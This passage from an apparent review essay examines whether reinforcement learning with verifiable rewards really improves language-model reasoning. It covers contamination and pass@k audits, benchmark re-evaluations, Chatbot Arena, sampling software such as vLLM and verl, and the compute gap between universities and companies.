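Two replies cast doubt on the size and meaning of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported scores for the untrained model that were too low. Another group's standardized evaluation had put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500 instead of 49.4%. From that higher baseline, training with random rewards would have added about 6 points and training with correct rewards about 14. These figures are rough because they mix two evaluation setups, but they suggest that much of the training taught the model to handle the test's format. The official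 figures from Qwen's developers were also higher than the baselines in these papers, so the company's numbers were more dependable in this case.

The other reply came mainly from Fudan University. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. Both scored zero on a newer test. The obvious explanation is that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. The group then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

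These explanations are compatible. Clipping explains why training on uninformative rewards strengthens a model's existing tendencies, and contamination explains why those tendencies lead to right answers on a familiar test. The Washington group's results on the 2025 AIME competition fit this, since the problems were newer than the models and spurious rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. But the Fudan experiment can't show that memory explains the whole effect, because novelty isn't the only difference between random arithmetic and competition mathematics.

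Later papers have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes internal changes that make a model rely on memorized answers, but it treats any question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help without contamination, but it checked the training problems for overlap, not the test, where the Fudan group had found a leak.

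### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

A larger audit examined whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, from Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. An invented case with two problems shows how one attempt and many attempts can give opposite results:

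| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images, on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of their training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast,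 raised a model's score at every number of attempts.

They also ran six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, in the same software. For each, they measured the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. The gaps ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points, so the choice of algorithm made little difference.

One objection is that a model with 256 attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that base models do this because of biases from pretraining. The Tsinghua group had checked solutions by hand for this problem. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. This is reassuring for school arithmetic, but the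 group checked only about half a dozen AIME problems per model.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) raises a more serious problem with the inference. It tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, while other problems that had been solvable no longer were. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model gains new abilities. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that the range of solvable problems narrows early in training, then expands if training continues for long enough.

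*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats hard problems as chains of easier ones, and suggests that the distinction between a new skill and a more consistent one may be unclear. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely for a test with 256 attempts to detect. If training on simpler problems raises each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem 36% of the time, even though it only became more consistent at each step.

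The dispute continues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Two surveys, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), say the answer depends partly on how well the base model already handles the task. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, and it means the Tsinghua result holds for the training methods and run lengths tested but shouldn't be taken as a general limit.

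### Gains that survive repeated testing

The standardized score of 64.3% came from researchers in Tübingen and Cambridge. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested recent small reasoning models with the same software and hardware. The 2024 AIME set has 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points, and a model's score can change by several points between runs that differ only in their random seed. They therefore averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500:

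| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| The same, after Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| The same, after DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| The same, after Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

Open-RS1, DeepScaleR and Oat-Zero all used reinforcement learning. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, which disappeared in the retest, while DeepScaleR's gains remained. Oat-Zero scored much higher than its base model on MATH-500 but not on the newer AIME, which suggests overfitting to familiar tests.

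Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better than reinforcement learning. The evidence for this is weaker, because the supervised models learned from the written reasoning of larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, and much of their advantage could have come from those models. They also saw no consistent loss of variety after reinforcement learning, but they looked at no more than ten attempts per problem, while the Tsinghua group's reversals appeared at tens or hundreds of attempts.

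Companies do some of this work too. According to Yue and colleagues, DeepSeek's GRPO paper had already reported a similar pattern in pass@k, on one model and two tests. DeepSeek also averaged 64 runs when it reported AIME scores for its distilled models, far more than many of the groups that built on them. The study of reinforcement learning at scale, run mostly by researchers at Meta, also compared other developers' recipes. But universities led all three of these audits, and companies have little to gain from publishing such results. A developer needs to know whether its own training worked, but it has less reason to announce that a popular model has seen the test questions, especially if it made the model. Audits therefore meet both conditions fairly well, although they depended on companies releasing the models.

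### Public tests

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, collected 12,500 problems from high-school math competitions in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Each problem has a difficulty from 1 to 5 and a final answer that takes only one form once a program has standardized the notation, so the program can mark a response by checking for an exact match.

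MATH, a university benchmark, was meant for measurement, but the answer key used to grade a finished model can also supply the ones and zeros that RLVR uses as rewards. For process supervision, OpenAI moved 4,500 of the 5,000 original test problems into training and kept the other 500 for testing, now known as MATH-500. Google DeepMind's self-training loop and DeepSeek's first GRPO experiments also used problems from MATH or related to it. The benchmark's popularity helps explain why copies of its problems ended up in pretraining data.

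The MATH benchmark is not a very distinctive university contribution, since companies also had good reason to build such tests and publish some of them. OpenAI released GSM8K in the same year. Its researchers also introduced the modern form of pass@k for testing code, and the Tsinghua audit used that measure.

Chatbot Arena is a better example. It began in May 2023 under LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. A visitor to the website writes any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models, which the site chooses. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can then vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and learns the models' names only after voting.

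Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the ratings should stay about the same if visitors become harsher on both answers by the same amount.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes, which agreed well with expert judgements. The total had passed 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Leading developers cited the Arena's rankings, which gave post-training teams a public target. Developers can also train on the votes, since each vote for one answer over another produces a preference pair. The Arena researchers used visitors' prompts to build Arena-Hard, the automated test on which Xiaomi's distilled model scored lower in creative writing.

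The basic procedure was not new, since Anthropic had already paid crowdworkers to compare anonymous models, but those models were its own. A company that ranked its competitors would have trouble persuading anyone that the ranking was fair, and the competitors would have little reason to take part. This gave a university group an advantage that would have been hard to buy. The votes still measure which answers visitors like, and those may not be the accurate ones.

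### Software for fast sampling

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO train on existing text, so a processor can work on all the tokens of a response at once. In reinforcement learning, the policy must first generate each response one token at a time. A single pass through the questions in the first GRPO experiments would require more than 9 million responses. Slow sampling leaves the expensive training hardware idle.

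To generate each token, a model uses two sets of numbers, called a key and a value, for every earlier token. It stores them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, and this cache uses a lot of memory. If a system reserves one continuous block of memory for the longest response it might need, much of that block stays empty. A 100-token response would use only about 5% of a block reserved for 2,048 tokens.

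*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced a solution borrowed from operating systems. PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks, stores them wherever there is free memory and keeps a table of their locations. With blocks of 16 tokens, the 100-token response needs seven blocks and leaves only 12 spaces unused. Responses to the same prompt can also share blocks, so 64 attempts at one question need only one copy of the question's cache. A team led from Berkeley built the method into a program called vLLM, which had two to four times the throughput of the best existing systems with no loss of accuracy.

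They measured this gain when serving users. The gain in training depends on how much of the time goes to sampling. If sampling takes 80% of a training step and becomes three times as fast, the whole step becomes about twice as fast. A separate sampling program can also cause the numerical mismatch that lowered the ceiling of Meta's early recipe.

Another program has to coordinate the two phases. The policy alternates between writing and training, and each phase works best with a different division of the parameters among the processors. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented a system that rearranges the parameters between phases without keeping redundant copies, and lets researchers write a new algorithm without reorganizing the underlying code. The Tsinghua group used its public version, verl, to compare its six algorithms. The software came from both a university and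 a company, though people sometimes count it among academic tools. The first author listed the University of Hong Kong as an affiliation, others worked at ByteDance, and the code appeared under the name of ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine.

Shared software only partly passes the test. Every company that serves a language model has a strong reason to make sampling faster, and some must have built private systems to do so. They have less reason to give such a system away, though NVIDIA is an exception. In an interview with the newsletter Turing Post, Lambert says that even well-funded laboratories use NVIDIA's open Megatron-LM software for pretraining. He also recalls an NVIDIA vice-president saying that the company develops open models partly to help sell its processors.

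### Simpler methods

DPO removed the separate reward model and the sampling loop from preference training. A university has a motive to simplify training in this way, since it may not be able to run PPO's four networks. A company that already has PPO working gains less from replacing it.

But companies also looked for simpler methods. Google developed SLiC-HF, and Cohere and DeepSeek dropped the value network. Memory and engineering time cost companies money, so they had good reasons to do this work, and they published some of it. DPO is an important university contribution, but simplification in general is the least distinctive of the four kinds of work.

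### The dispute over academia's role

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, makes the much broader claim that academic researchers "invented nearly all of the core technologies underpinning AI". Its examples are the founding of Stanford's AI laboratory in 1963 and AlexNet, an image classifier built at the University of Toronto in 2012. Neither concerns post-training, where universities account for about six of ten well-known methods even under the most generous way of counting authors. The claim may be closer to the truth for the field's first fifty years, but it needs more support than two examples because it comes from a university institute arguing for public investment in academic research.

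In 2020, some people on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, thought that the usual estimates of the amount of AI safety research overlooked a large academic contribution. Others doubted that much of this academic work addressed the dangers that worried them most. The discussion is not direct evidence about where methods such as DPO or GRPO came from, because it took place before InstructGPT and safety research includes a great deal besides post-training.

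Lambert told Turing Post that academia is now "in a lull of influence" on the science of AI. The interviewer's introduction connects this loss of influence to the growth of training runs. Lambert calls it short-sighted to conclude that academic research doesn't matter, because he expects universities to explore ideas in ways companies can't. He was speaking of AI research as a whole, but his reasons apply to post-training. He describes reinforcement learning software as increasingly complex. He also says that good open data are rare and that the leading companies buy much of theirs. He advises most academics to work on longer-term problems in less crowded areas, since only a few university groups have the resources and industry connections to compete on improving current models.

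The compute divide, the gap in processing power between universities and companies, helps explain the lull. Klyman and colleagues report that companies have more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities and build models 50 times as large. Academics with access to graphics processors typically have between one and eight. Princeton announced a purchase of 300 high-end processors in the same week that Meta announced a purchase of 350,000. These figures mostly reflect the ability to build whole models, so they are more relevant to pretraining than to post-training.

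In post-training, the compute divide limits university audits much less than it limits university attempts to develop methods at scale. If differences between processors are ignored, the 28-day reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 would have occupied three-quarters of Princeton's 300 new processors. The experiments in the Meta-based scaling study would have taken all 300 for about eight weeks, and a group with eight processors would have needed more than five years. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their standardized evaluations on a rented machine with a single processor.
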